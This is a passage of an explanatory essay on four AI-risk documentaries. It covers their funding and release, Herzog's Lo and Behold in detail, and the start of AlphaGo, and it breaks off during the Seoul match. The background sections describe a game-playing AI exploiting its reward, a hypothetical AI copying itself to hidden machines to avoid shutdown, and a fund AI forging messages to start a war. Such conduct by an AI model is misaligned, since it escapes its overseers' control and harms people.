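# Documentary films about AI risk, 2016 to 2019: Lo and Behold, AlphaGo, Do You Trust This Computer? and iHuman

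## The AI debate of 2014 to 2016 and the four films that took it up

Between 2016 and 2019, four feature documentaries brought the argument over dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) to cinema, festival and streaming audiences. Werner Herzog's *Lo and Behold, Reveries of the Connected World* (2016) is mainly about the internet but also covers AI. Greg Kohs's *AlphaGo* (2017) follows a match between a computer program and a champion of the board game Go. Chris Paine's *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018) surveys AI as a whole, with attention to its dangers, and Tonje Hessen Schei's *iHuman* (2019) treats AI as an instrument of power.

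Specialists had argued about dangerous machines for decades, but the argument reached newspaper readers in 2014, through a book, alarming remarks by famous people and a new institute. It was still fairly new to them when Herzog's *Lo and Behold* opened in 2016. Several of the people involved later appeared in the films.

### Four ideas behind the argument

A superintelligence is a machine intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, including chemistry, programming and negotiation. AlphaGo, the program in Kohs's film, beat one of the world's strongest Go players, but it was not a superintelligence because it could only play Go.

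A misspecified objective is a goal given to a machine that leaves out things people care about, so that pursuing it does harm. Researchers at OpenAI, an AI laboratory, published a harmless example in December 2016. They had trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, and rewarded it for points, assuming that a boat collecting points would also finish the race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 percent more than human players.

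When a program behaves badly in a video game, people can stop it and rewrite the reward. Loss of control is the danger that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system more capable than they are. For example, a system that manages a company's computers might anticipate that engineers will shut it down and copy itself to machines they don't know about. A sufficiently capable planner has a reason to avoid being shut down, even without malice, because it will achieve less of its goal, whatever that is, once it is off.

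Together, these ideas form the argument that worried people in 2014. Nobody knows how to write down everything humans care about. A very capable machine will pursue what its makers did write down, and by the time they notice what they left out, they may be unable to fix it. Every step is open to dispute. A sceptic can say that engineers will find these faults while their systems are still weak enough to fix, or that such machines are too far off to worry about. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI research team Google Brain and later one of Paine's interviewees, made the second objection in 2015, when he compared fear of evil AI to fear of overpopulation on Mars.

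Present harms are damage from AI already in use or close to it, such as surveillance, manipulation, job loss and biased decisions. For instance, a police force might decide where to send patrols using a program trained on old arrest records, which would send officers back to the neighbourhoods where past officers had made the most arrests. IDFA's entry for *iHuman* describes this sort of case when it mentions law-enforcement algorithms that enhance existing biases. Such a program is not very capable, and its owners could turn it off at any time. The remedies for present harms are courts, regulators and better data, whereas loss of control is an unsolved technical problem. People who accept both dangers can still disagree about which deserves more attention.

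### How the warnings became public

On 1 May 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published an article in the British newspaper *The Independent*. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, unless people learned to avoid the risks. That summer the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a long and rather technical book that became a bestseller. He argued that the first superintelligent machine might gain power faster than anyone could respond, which would leave its makers only one chance to get its goals right.

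Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in August 2014 and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he called AI probably humanity's biggest existential threat, meaning a threat to the survival of the species. Hawking told the BBC in December that full AI could end the human race. Neither man built AI systems for a living, but their opinions spread more widely than Bostrom's reasoning did. Paine borrowed their vocabulary in his August 2018 *Director's Statement* for *Do You Trust This Computer?*, where he said he had wanted to explore the risks that Hawking called "existential".

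Tegmark, who taught at MIT, had founded the Future of Life Institute with Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and several others. The institute works on dangers from powerful technologies. In 2015 it published two open letters that people often confuse.

The January letter is about beneficial AI in general. It followed a conference of academics and company researchers in Puerto Rico and came with a list of research priorities. The signatories asked for more work on making AI systems robust and making sure they do what people want. They did not ask for a ban or a pause, which helps explain why so many people who built AI for a living could sign. Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants the same month.

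The July letter, released at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, is about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision for each attack. It warned of an arms race and called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Its case did not depend on superintelligence, since it said armies could have such weapons within years. One of the four films treats the two letters as one. The "no killer robots" letter that Paine praised in his statement is a third document, a 2018 pledge in which 160 companies and 2,400 individuals promised not to make, trade or use such weapons themselves.

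OpenAI, which ran the boat-race experiment, began in December 2015 as a non-profit company. Musk and the investor Sam Altman co-chaired it, and its backers pledged a billion dollars. Its founders said they wanted to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, free of the need to make a profit. They responded to the warnings about AI by building the technology themselves, and some signatories of the January letter were not reassured.

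Three months later, in March 2016, a program from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. Expert players and AI researchers had thought such mastery was at least a decade away, as Hollander wrote in *AlphaGo*, his programme note for the Tribeca Film Festival. The match showed that experts could misjudge the pace of the field by a wide margin, and the people who had issued the warnings could point to it, but it was not evidence that superintelligence was near.

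Many of the people in this debate appear in the films. Musk speaks in both Herzog's film and Paine's, Tegmark and Russell speak in Paine's, and Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, is a principal figure in *iHuman*. Wild About Movies, a film-listings site, includes Bostrom and the astronomer Martin Rees in the cast of *AlphaGo*.

### How an expert-interview documentary is made

An expert-interview documentary consists mainly of interviews with specialists, cut together with archive and illustrative footage. Chris Paine's *Do You Trust This Computer?* is the purest example among the four films. Paine told the film blogger Vanessa McMahon, in *Interview with Writer/Director Chris Paine for 'Do You Trust this Computer'*, that producers need weeks or months to secure each prominent speaker. His team recorded hundreds of hours of interviews and spent a year cutting them down to just over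 75 minutes.

The Film Collaborative's page for *Do You Trust This Computer?* lists 26 cast members and a running time of 78 minutes, which would average three minutes per person even if the film showed nothing else. In three minutes a specialist can state a conclusion and perhaps give an example, but can hardly explain the reasoning or answer someone who disagrees. The editor can also set two speakers side by side who never met or heard each other's claims, so that what looks like a debate on screen was composed by the filmmakers.

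Filmmakers also simplify on purpose. In Ain't It Cool News' *The Thinking Game Streams this Friday*, an interview about their later film on DeepMind, Kohs and his producer Gary Krieg said they asked scientists to explain things as if to a five-year-old. Kohs admitted that test audiences had not understood the early cuts and that the team had to pare them back. He told Jackson Wild, a film organisation, that knowing nothing about Go or the program had helped him on *AlphaGo* because it let him approach the interviews with pure curiosity. *AlphaGo* fits the form loosely, however, since Kohs had an event to film, with a winner and a loser, and did not have to build a story from interviews. Schei used an animated structure that grows more autonomous as the film goes on to tie *iHuman* together.

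The Film Collaborative offers a time-coded dialogue list for Paine's film. A dialogue list is a written record of everything said in a finished film, made for subtitlers and distributors. It is far better evidence of what a speaker claimed than a reviewer's memory, although it includes only what remained after editing.

### Who pays

The four films had very different funders. *Lo and Behold* started as advertising for NETSCOUT, which sells network-monitoring and security products. The company wanted a campaign about the people who keep the internet running, and its agency, Pereira O'Dell, suggested a web series by Herzog. During the shoot Herzog told them they had a feature film. The agency's *How a Brand and Ad Agency Made Werner Herzog's New Hit Sundance Doc Possible* reprints a Fast Company article in which NETSCOUT's marketing chief, Jim McNeil, described a seven-figure investment and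 several moments when colleagues nearly cancelled the project. McNeil was proud that no NETSCOUT equipment or staff appear on screen. The company still shaped the content. NETSCOUT (2016) claimed a key role in developing the story, and one of the film's themes, the fragility of the network, is also the reason customers buy the company's products.

The subject of *AlphaGo* and the people who commissioned its first footage belonged to the same company. Krieg, who was working at Google's Creative Lab, told Ain't It Cool News that DeepMind's co-founder, Demis Hassabis, had asked the lab whether it could send a camera crew to Seoul. By the second day there, the crew had decided to make a feature. Krieg did not say who paid for it, and Moxie Pictures' credits for *AlphaGo* name producers and a production company but no funder.

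Paine made *Do You Trust This Computer?* through his own company, Papercut Films. The Numbers, a film-industry database, lists Papercut, Diamond Docs and Cinetic under production and financing. Musk later paid for a free weekend of streaming, and the production credits don't mention his funding.

Schei relied on public and charitable money, as is usual for a European documentary. Her sales agent, Cinephil, credits the Norwegian Film Institute's Nye Veier scheme, the free-speech foundation Fritt Ord, Arts Council Norway and the European Union's Creative Europe Media programme, among others, and the broadcasters NRK in Norway and ARTE/ZDF in France and Germany. Filmmakers who depend on grants have to persuade committees of a film's public value before it is made. The text for *iHuman* at Good Pitch, a forum where documentary makers present projects to possible backers, accordingly describes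 a film about safe AI, the common good and the need for international regulation. These funding arrangements help to explain why a network company's film dwells on the network and a grant-funded one on regulation, though they do not prove that a funder dictated a line in any of the four films.

### How the films reach viewers

A documentary usually begins its release at a festival, where a sales agent offers the rights to distributors. *Lo and Behold* premiered at Sundance in January 2016, and its agent, Submarine, sold the worldwide rights to Magnolia Pictures within days. According to Screen Daily, Magnolia reportedly outbid several streaming services. The film opened in American cinemas on 19 August and in Britain in October. Such cinema runs are often short, but they bring reviews that help sell the film to people at home. *AlphaGo* went from Tribeca to a small cinema release in September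 2017, then to Netflix, and later to YouTube, where it is free.

Paine's release followed a different order. The film opened in Los Angeles in April 2018 and streamed free that same week, before any festival had shown it. It returned to cinemas on 17 August, according to What Not to Doc's *In Theatres* (2018), and What Not to Doc's *On VOD* (2018) lists it on paid video on demand a week later.

Screenings by schools and community groups come last in a film's release and can continue for years. A cinema ticket or home subscription does not include the right to show a film to an audience, so groups buy a licence. For *Do You Trust This Computer?*, ROCO Films offers a screening licence with a DVD, a link that works for 72 hours, a streaming subscription for institutions, and a DVD for classroom use only. It offers the same choices for *AlphaGo*. It also has a 60-minute version of *iHuman*, which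 would fit a television hour or a long lesson. This version is almost 40 minutes shorter than the one shown at festivals, so the two may present rather different arguments.

Sources differ slightly on two of the films' running times and on where Paine's film premiered. NETSCOUT advertised *Lo and Behold* as 90 minutes long, but the British Film Institute's entry for *Lo and Behold Reveries of the Connected World* gives 98. Paine gave the length of *Do You Trust This Computer?* as 76 minutes and ROCO Films gave 79, while The Film Collaborative and The Numbers both give 78. Digital Trends' *Documentary 'Do You Trust This Computer?' free to stream* put the premiere at Laemmle's Monica cinema. The press release, Cinetic Media and Papercut Films' *Artificial Intelligence Documentary Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018), places it at the Regency Village Theatre, followed by a run at Laemmle's Monica,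 and What Not to Doc also names the Regency. The sales territories for *iHuman* come from the British Council's entry for *iHuman*, and the premiere date for *AlphaGo* comes from the American Go Association's *New AlphaGo doc premieres at NYC Tribeca filmfest* (2017).

| | *Lo and Behold* | *AlphaGo* | *Do You Trust This Computer?* | *iHuman* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Werner Herzog | Greg Kohs | Chris Paine | Tonje Hessen Schei |
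| Year | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
| Country | USA | USA | USA | Norway, Denmark |
| Length | 98 minutes | 90 minutes | 78 minutes | 99 minutes |
| Funder or sponsor | NETSCOUT | Not public; Google's Creative Lab arranged the first filming | Papercut Films, Diamond Docs and Cinetic (production and financing companies) | Norwegian Film Institute, Fritt Ord, Creative Europe Media and others; broadcasters NRK and ARTE/ZDF |
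| First showing | Sundance Film Festival, 23 January 2016 | Tribeca Film Festival, New York, 21 April 2017 | Regency Village Theatre, Los Angeles, 5 April 2018 | IDFA, Amsterdam, 23 November 2019 |
| Distributor or sales company | Magnolia Pictures | Netflix; ROCO Films for schools | Self-distributed at first; then Sony in the USA and Cinetic abroad | Cinephil; ROCO Films in the USA; Euforia Film in Norway |
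| Main speakers | Elon Musk, Sebastian Thrun, Leonard Kleinrock | Lee Sedol, Demis Hassabis, David Silver, Aja Huang, Fan Hui | Elon Musk, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, Andrew Ng, Jonathan Nolan and 21 others | Jürgen Schmidhuber, Ilya Sutskever, Michal Kosinski, Kara Swisher, Philip Alston |

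## Lo and Behold (2016): Werner Herzog on the internet and thinking machines

Werner Herzog, the German director of *Fitzcarraldo* and *Grizzly Man*, turned NETSCOUT down twice before he agreed to the web series, which was meant to show what happens when connections fail. NETSCOUT's marketing chief, Jim McNiel, described the exchange in an Adweek article reprinted in Mitnick Security's *An Unexpected Journey With Werner Herzog*. Herzog first said he did not do commercials. When McNiel pointed out that Herzog had already made a campaign film for AT&T about texting while driving, Herzog said the internet did not interest him enough.

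Soon afterwards a severed fibre-optic cable cut off the internet in large parts of Arizona. McNiel sent Herzog a news report in which students were crying because they could not hand in their homework. Herzog rang him to ask what was so bad about losing the internet, since people would only go back to the 1980s, when he had managed fine. McNiel told him they would go back to the 1880s. That persuaded Herzog, and it is more or less the argument of the film's middle chapters.

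Herzog explained the first refusal in *Does The Internet Dream About Itself?*, an interview extract on the website of Saville Productions, the film's production company. He had thought the offer was for an advertisement, and he feels uncomfortable in a consumer civilisation and does not want to promote it. He asked McNiel for a feature in the summer of 2015, after filming at the hackers' convention Def Con in Las Vegas, and already had the Academy Awards in mind.

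### What the sponsor shaped

Herzog said that NETSCOUT left him completely alone. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, reported that he had final cut, the right to decide the finished version, and that the company asked only that he remove some of the more abhorrent comments by internet trolls, which he agreed to do. McNiel remembers having a larger role. Redding and Hunt report in *The Two Werner Herzogs* that he came up with the ten-chapter structure and the list of interviewees, although Herzog did his own research and suggested names. McNiel also told them that he had to rein Herzog in when the material became too dark.

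The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Final cut gives a director control of the edit, but the list of interviewees determines beforehand what footage there will be to edit. Both men also had reasons to favor their own versions, since a marketing chief wants credit for a successful campaign and a director with Herzog's reputation wants to have worked alone. Dave Arnold, the creative director at Pereira O'Dell, contradicted McNiel on the chapters, telling Fast Company in 2016 that Herzog himself had seen the film as a story in chapters, starting with the birth of the internet.

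According to Redding and Hunt, NETSCOUT's annual media impressions, a rough count of how often people could have come across its name, rose from between 1.5 and 2.5 billion to more than 25 billion in the year after the premiere. The producer, Rupert Maconick, told PressKitchen that the company had bought no advertising for this and had made its money back. The film also won an advertising-industry award for branded content. Redding and Hunt call it a commercial, and complain that critics at Sundance mentioned the sponsor without asking what it wanted. But *Computer love* (2016), a Guardian article about the first trailers, had raised the question before the festival began, suggesting that the talented "guardians" praised in one trailer might well work for the company paying for the film.

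McNiel's three planned themes were people's dependence on the connected world, its protection and its promise. AI fits only the last, if any, and the sponsor, a network-monitoring firm, had no product to protect against a thinking internet. So the sponsor probably influenced the AI material less than any other part of the film.

### The ten chapters

The first chapter recounts how, on 29 October 1969, Leonard Kleinrock and his colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to send the word "login" to a computer at the Stanford Research Institute. The system crashed after two letters, so the first message was "lo", and Herzog took his title from it. He also visits the houseboat of Ted Nelson, who coined the word "hypertext" and spent years on a rival design for linking documents. Some people think Nelson is mad, but Herzog tells him that he appears to be the only one around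 who is clinically sane. Nelson is so pleased that he photographs the crew.

"The Glory of the Net" is the hopeful chapter, covering free online teaching, self-driving cars and Foldit, an online game whose players helped scientists work out the structure of a retrovirus enzyme. "The Dark Side" has one scene, in which the family of Nikki Catsouras, who died in a car crash in 2006 at 18, describe how a photograph of her body leaked, how strangers joked about it, and how someone emailed it to her father. Her mother calls the internet a manifestation of the Antichrist.

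The fourth chapter is about people who live without the internet. Some believe that wireless signals make them ill and have moved to Green Bank, West Virginia, where the authorities restrict those signals to protect a radio telescope. Others are recovering from internet addiction at a treatment centre near Seattle. The fifth chapter asks what would happen if the whole network failed, and the sixth is about hackers and cyberwar. The central figure of the sixth is Kevin Mitnick, who got past Motorola's defences by charming office workers on the phone.

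Chapter seven is about Mars and chapter eight about AI. "The Internet of Me" describes imagined devices that anticipate their owners' wishes. In the last chapter, on the future, Marcel Just, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, speculates that people may one day "tweet" their thoughts. Herzog ends the film back in Green Bank, where folk musicians play together without using phones.

### Robot footballers, self-driving cars and a cockroach

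Herzog introduces thinking machines long before the chapter on AI. He filmed much of this material at Carnegie Mellon, where researchers were building a robot football team that they hoped would beat the human world champions. Jonathan Romney, in Film Comment's *Film of the Week*, compares the players to little self-propelled dustbins. Each one decides for itself what to do, and can recognise its team-mates, pass, block and shoot. One of the researchers, Joydeep Biswas, is especially fond of Robot 8, and answers "We do love Robot 8" when Herzog asks whether he loves it.

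Fuller Studio's critic enjoyed this scene most, and noticed that one robot consistently outscores the others although its makers have no idea why. The critic wonders whether an artificial Pelé has emerged. A better motor, a better position on the pitch or luck could also explain the scoring, and the researchers would have to rule those out before crediting talent. The critic found the scientists a little too excited, and was surprised that Herzog, of all directors, let so many of them describe best cases unchallenged.

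Sebastian Thrun, the Stanford roboticist who taught the free online course, makes the film's best case for machine learning, in which a program improves from examples instead of following hand-written rules. When a person crashes a car, only that driver learns from the mistake, but Thrun says a self-driving car can pass the lesson to every other car at once, so that they never make the same mistake again.

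Shared learning is a real advantage. Engineers can collect a recording of the failure, train the driving program on it and send the new version to the whole fleet, so a car in Ohio benefits from an accident in California. But "never" is too strong. A program trained on a cyclist swerving at dusk may still misjudge a cyclist swerving in rain. Cars that share a program also share its faults, and a bad update would reach all of them as quickly as a good one. This connects Thrun's argument to Herzog's worry about relying on one fragile network, but the film's reviewers don't report that Herzog made the connection.

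Another roboticist is far more modest. "It'll be great when we have anything resembling the intelligence of a cockroach," he tells Herzog, who goes on to ask how valuable the cockroach is to him. A cockroach can cross unfamiliar ground, find food and escape danger. Programs had already beaten people at chess, but chess has fixed rules and a small board, and skill at it doesn't carry over to these tasks. AlphaGo's victory, less than two months after the film's premiere, didn't give machines these abilities either.

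Herzog also filmed CHIMP, a four-limbed robot at Carnegie Mellon's National Robotics Engineering Center, and interviewed its lead engineer, Mike Vande Weghe (Rea and Spice, 2016, *CMU Scientists Star in Werner Herzog's Latest Film*). In the film, CHIMP hangs in the air and tests its limbs on its own. The film site Pajiba joked that CHIMP was building an army, but a self-test is little evidence of intelligence.

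### Whether the internet dreams of itself

The strangest claim about AI in the film comes from a man whom Shepherd Express, a Milwaukee newspaper, describes as an internet pioneer. He says he can imagine AI evolving spontaneously on the internet and cannot say "that it hasn't happened already", because it would not necessarily reveal itself. Nobody could test this, since the network would look the same whether or not it contained a hidden mind. The claim also lacks a mechanism. Evolution needs things that copy themselves, vary, and survive or die according to how well they do. Computer viruses copy themselves, but programmers write them, and they are far simpler than a mind. The warnings of 2014 were about systems that companies build on purpose, so they did not depend on an accident of this kind.

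Herzog credits the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz with saying that war sometimes dreams of itself, and he asks several interviewees in the film whether the internet does too. In Popular Science's *Werner Herzog On The Intersection of Humanity and Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he called this the deepest question he had while making the film. He wondered whether the internet might already be dreaming and hiding it, and said he felt instinctively that it would become complex enough to reflect on itself. He was otherwise fairly relaxed about AI, which he thought replaced people only in very specific tasks and created many other jobs.

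Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, gives the cleverest answer: "The web is the internet dreaming of itself." Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web and chose not to patent it, so anyone could build websites on top of the existing network. Zittrain's answer turns a question about machine consciousness into one about what people make when they don't have to pay for permission.

In *Werner Herzog Wants To Know*, Atkinson thought the question unanswerable but believed it contained a better one, about when all that data and analysis becomes an intelligence of its own and what it will do then. He wished that Herzog had taken a few AI classes and gone further. Whether a machine has an inner life is a separate question from whether it can act in ways its makers did not intend. As Elon Musk explains in the film, a machine could act in such ways without any inner life.

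### Musk's fund and the war

Musk talks partly about Mars, where he wants a colony as a safeguard in case a catastrophe wipes out humanity on Earth. He says the first crewed mission would probably be one-way, and Herzog immediately volunteers. An astronomer objects that people will take their bad thoughts and emotional troubles with them wherever they go. When Herzog asks about dreams, Musk stares at the floor for a while, then says he remembers only the nightmares, without describing them.

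Musk is more specific about AI in a clip that Hackett (2016) published in Fortune two days before the film's American release, under the title *Watch Elon Musk Divulge His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence*. He says the biggest risk is "not that the AI will develop a will of its own" but that it will follow the will of the people who "establish its utility function". A utility function is the rule a machine uses to score possible outcomes, and the machine takes the action it expects to score highest. Musk imagines a hedge fund or private equity fund that asks its AI only to maximise the value of its portfolio. The AI could decide that the best way is to "short consumer stocks, go long defense stocks, and start a war".

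Motherboard's transcript differs slightly from Fortune's wording. In it, Musk refers to the head of a fund and describes the strategy without the hedge "could decide". The steps and their order are the same in both versions, but Fortune's is safer to quote because it accompanied the clip.

To short a share is to borrow it, sell it and buy it back later, which makes money if the price has fallen. To go long is to buy a share and wait for it to rise. Suppose the fund shorts $50 million of consumer shares and buys $50 million of defence shares. If a war pushed the consumer shares down 20 percent and the defence shares up 30 percent, the fund would make $10 million on the first bet and $15 million on the second, or $25 million altogether. Assume it makes nothing if there is no war.

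If the chance of such a war is 1 percent when the AI does nothing, the expected profit is 1 percent of $25 million, or $250,000. If the AI can raise the chance to 50 percent, perhaps by forging military messages, the expected profit becomes $12.5 million. A machine that maximises only expected portfolio value will forge the messages, because the deaths do not lower its score.

This is a misspecified objective. The managers told the machine to maximise V, the value of the portfolio, but they wanted V minus H, where H is the harm to everyone else. They left H out because no human employee would have needed to be told. Forbidding the machine to start wars would rule out only one of the harms in H. The machine could also move prices by spreading a convincing rumour of war or contaminating a rival company's food. OpenAI's researchers made the same mistake with their boat race.

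Musk's summary is slightly off, since the managers never wanted a war. The difficulty is that the machine follows their instruction to the letter but departs from their will. His example also assumes a lot. Ordinary trading programs do little besides place orders, so this one would need to understand politics well enough to plan a war, have some way to cause it, and go unnoticed by everyone at the fund. Musk does not explain how it could do any of this. He gives a good reason to think that a very capable machine could do terrible harm without malice, but no reason to think that such a machine was close.

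Herzog then cuts to a statue in the reception area at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. It is a Cylon, one of the murderous robots in the television series *Battlestar Galactica*. Herzog remarks that an attack of the kind Musk describes would be "much more prosaic" than an invasion by these aliens. The joke is good and also accurate, because nobody in Musk's example hates anybody.

### What frightened Herzog more

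Herzog gives AI one of the film's ten chapters and spends more time on how much people depend on a network that could fail. Lucianne Walkowicz, an astronomer at the Adler Planetarium in Chicago, tells him about the Carrington Event, a solar storm in 1859 that wrecked telegraph equipment. She says no storm as large has happened since people came to rely on modern electronics, but even smaller flares disrupt communications, satellites and the power grid. The cosmologist Lawrence Krauss says that if a flare destroyed the world's information systems, civilisation would collapse because people would not remember how they used to live.

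Herzog gives roughly the same authority to Walkowicz, who describes things that have happened in her own field, and to Krauss, who predicts how billions of people would behave, which cosmology does not equip him to do. One of the early engineers makes a firmer point about the network's fragility. He explains that its designers had no reason to plan for viruses or identity theft because they built it for a fairly small number of people who trusted one another.

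Herzog fears that the machines will shut down by themselves and leave people helpless. This is nearly the reverse of the argument about superintelligence, in which people lose control of a machine that nobody can switch off.

Herzog also fears what the network does to people while it is working. At the treatment centre, the addiction specialist Hilarie Cash tells him about a South Korean couple so absorbed in an online game about raising a little girl that their real baby starved. Herzog adds in his narration, without offering evidence, that it is "not uncommon" for teenage gamers in South Korea to wear nappies so that they don't lose points by going to the bathroom. The Catsouras family's story is much better founded, and the harm in it came from cruel people using a photograph and email, not from advanced technology.

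Jones (2016), in *Lo and Behold*, a review for the Austin Chronicle, describes Herzog as "shifting his weight between awe and dread". Appleyard (2016), in *Net effect*, a review for The Spectator, thought the dread grew steadily from chapter to chapter, and left the cinema with the sense that all this ingenuity was leading to "the termination of the human". No one in the AI chapter makes so strong a claim. His impression comes from the accumulation of addiction, trolling, robots and solar flares, and from Herzog's voice.

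### Audience and critics

Magnolia Pictures opened the film in 39 American cinemas. It took $114,273 in its first weekend and $122,322 in its second, and never played in more than 51 cinemas at once. The Numbers' *Movie Comparison* lists final totals of $594,912 in America and $446,368 abroad, or $1,041,280 worldwide. At eight or nine dollars a ticket, the American total comes to about 70,000 admissions.

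The box-office figures leave out everyone who watched at home. The Creators Project, Vice's arts site, noted that the film was available on demand, on Amazon and on iTunes while it was still in cinemas. The cinema run cannot have repaid NETSCOUT's seven-figure investment, since cinemas usually keep around half of ticket sales. If the company did recover its money, as Maconick said, most of it must have come from selling the rights to Magnolia.

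Critics liked the film. Rotten Tomatoes counted about 92 percent of 144 reviews as positive. Apple TV's listing shows an earlier count of 132 out of 143, with an average rating of 7.5 out of 10. Rotten Tomatoes' percentage measures how many critics approved, not how strongly. Metacritic, which averages critics' grades, gave the film a good but less impressive 76 out of 100, based on 28 reviews.

Critics mostly complained that the film is scattered and shallow. Romney called it a series of unconnected sketches and found it "infuriatingly cursory" to represent the dark side of the internet by a single family. He also thought Herzog was a poor interviewer because he was too busy enjoying his guests to press them. When Herzog asks the security analyst Shawn Carpenter whether a cyberwar might be going on unnoticed, Carpenter says "Sure", and the discussion ends there. *Werner Herzog takes on the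 Internet* (Ivers, 2016) quotes A. O. Scott of the New York Times, who called the film "impressionistic rather than comprehensive" and regretted how little it covered connectivity as a tool of corporate and state power. Schei made that the subject of *iHuman* three years later.

Herzog is too polite to question what Thrun concludes from his online course. Thrun taught the same class to 200 Stanford students and to 160,000 people online, and when he ranked them together, the top 412 were all online students. He concluded that for every great Stanford student there were 412 even better ones in the world. But if the two groups had been equally able, about 800 online students would on average have beaten the best Stanford student, because there were so many more of them. So the result is not evidence that the online students were better than Stanford's, and if anything it points slightly the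 other way. Thrun could still fairly say that he had found hundreds of brilliant people whom Stanford had missed, and a follow-up question from Herzog might have separated that claim from the other one.

Herzog's defenders reply that he was never trying to be thorough. In *The Future More Vivid*, Gray groups the film with Herzog's documentaries about burning oil fields and Antarctic researchers, which aim less to inform than to make the world look strange. Gray considers it one of Herzog's best in recent years, and likes how the camera lingers on engineers who are bashful about how much their work excites them. Herzog has described his method similarly. "Illumination is more important than facts," he told an audience in June 2016, adding that he was looking for a deeper poetry, according to Movie Mom's *Werner Herzog and "Lo and Behold"* (2016).

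This is a fair defence of the houseboat and the musicians of Green Bank, since nobody needs to check them, but it is weaker for the AI chapter, where the guests make claims that could be right or wrong. One thinks robots have yet to match an insect, another suspects a mind may already be hiding on the network, and Herzog challenges neither claim.

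## AlphaGo (2017): one Go match filmed from inside DeepMind

Greg Kohs filmed a machine beating a Go champion in Seoul, whereas Herzog's guests mostly talked about what machines might do one day. Kohs's film is the easiest of the four to follow, and the only one whose main subject, DeepMind, asked to be filmed.

### Who asked for the film and who paid

Kohs spent ten years at NFL Films, which makes films about American football. According to The Express Tribune's *Inside the AI lab that made history* (2026), he operated the "weasel cam", searching stadiums for emotional moments away from the field. He had also worked for Google's Creative Lab, so it already trusted him when DeepMind's Demis Hassabis asked it for a crew. His producer, Gary Krieg, told Ain't It Cool News that they also wanted to film in London in the weeks before the match, to catch "code lock", the point after which the programmers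 could make no more changes.

Tënk, a documentary streaming service, lists a second production company, Global Production Network, but that does not identify the funder. It is also not publicly known whether DeepMind could ask for changes to the cut. Herzog and NETSCOUT did tell reporters who had decided what on *Lo and Behold*, though their accounts differed. Google paid for Kohs's second film about the laboratory, *The Thinking Game*, and owns the rights to it, according to Infobae's *El documental de Google DeepMind que muestra cómo AlphaFold revolucionó la biología* (2026). Google may well have paid for *AlphaGo* too, but that is a guess.

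Krieg described one piece of direction from Hassabis, who told the filmmakers early on to "focus on why we're doing it, not how we're doing it." Krieg liked the advice because it kept their attention on people. It also suited DeepMind, since it favored a film about the builders' hopes over one that would have to cover money, computers and data.

According to the film blog J.B. Spins, Kohs clearly had unrestricted access to DeepMind's team but not to Lee Sedol's. Viewers therefore watch the match from the control room with the programmers, who read out the program's predictions and worry aloud. Lee appears mostly at the board and in interviews, where he is quiet and shy.

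### How AlphaGo chose a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and each tries to surround territory and capture the other's stones. According to the film, a Go position has about 200 possible moves, compared with 20 in chess. Looking four moves ahead means considering 1.6 billion sequences in Go and 160,000 in chess, so no program can check every sequence in Go.

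AlphaGo narrowed the search with two neural networks, which are large collections of numbers that training adjusts until the output is useful. The policy network proposed moves by estimating how likely a strong human was to play each one. It had trained on 160,000 games by top players, according to a review in MIT Technology Review by Brenden Lake, a data scientist at New York University. AlphaGo then played 30 million games against itself, which improved its play and supplied examples for a value network. The value network estimated each side's chance of winning from a given position.

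During a game, AlphaGo used the two networks in a tree search. It tried the moves that the policy network favoured, then the likely replies, then the answers to those. It scored the resulting positions with the value network and by playing quick, rough games to the end, then searched the branches that scored well more deeply. It played the move it had searched most. AlphaGo chose moves only to maximise its chance of winning, regardless of the margin, so some of them looked timid to people counting territory.

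Kohs covers this briefly. Jennie Kermode (2017), who gave the film four stars at Eye for Film, thought it included enough technical explanation for viewers to follow the story without being distracted from it. Lake objected to a scene in which the team loads version 18 of AlphaGo onto a laptop and packs it in a briefcase for the flight, which implies that the laptop alone could play Lee. For the match against its first professional opponent, the program had run on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, and it possibly used more in Seoul. The briefcase makes DeepMind look like a small team with a clever idea, but the team also had a great deal of Google's hardware.

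### Fan Hui and the fault in the program

Fan Hui, the Chinese-born European champion, was the first professional to face AlphaGo, at DeepMind's London office in October 2015. He was confident, because "it is just a program". After his first losses he took an hour's walk to calm his nerves, then returned and lost again, laughing in disbelief. "I don't understand myself anymore," he said. He lost all five games, and when the news came out his wife told him not to look at the internet, where he might find other players criticising him.

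Fan then joined DeepMind as an adviser and sparring partner. The Verge's review of the film, *How will we face being defeated by machines?* (2017), calls him its most open and poetic voice, and notes that he referees in Seoul though AlphaGo has plainly won him over by then. Mueller (2017), who gave the film three stars out of four for OnMilwaukee, thought this long first act was a false start, with too many experts explaining why everything mattered. But Fan's defeat prepares viewers for Lee's, because they have already seen a proud man lose and come out cheerful.

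Shortly before the trip to Seoul, the team discovers a fault, which Crosbie describes in *The Strange Beauty of 'AlphaGo'* as a bug that could send the program's whole decision-making out of control. The team tries various fixes, runs out of time and freezes the code with the fault still in it.

Lee, who had won 18 world titles, predicts that he will win "five to zero, or perhaps four to one". This was a sensible forecast, since Fan held the second-lowest of the nine professional ranks and Lee the highest, and nobody outside DeepMind knew how much the program had improved since October.

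### Five games in Seoul

The match ran from 9 to 15 March 2016, with a million-dollar prize. In the first game, which Lee loses, he sits across from Aja Huang, a DeepMind programmer who places the stones for AlphaGo. Lee glances up at him, as he would to read an opponent's face, and then remembers that Huang is not his opponent.

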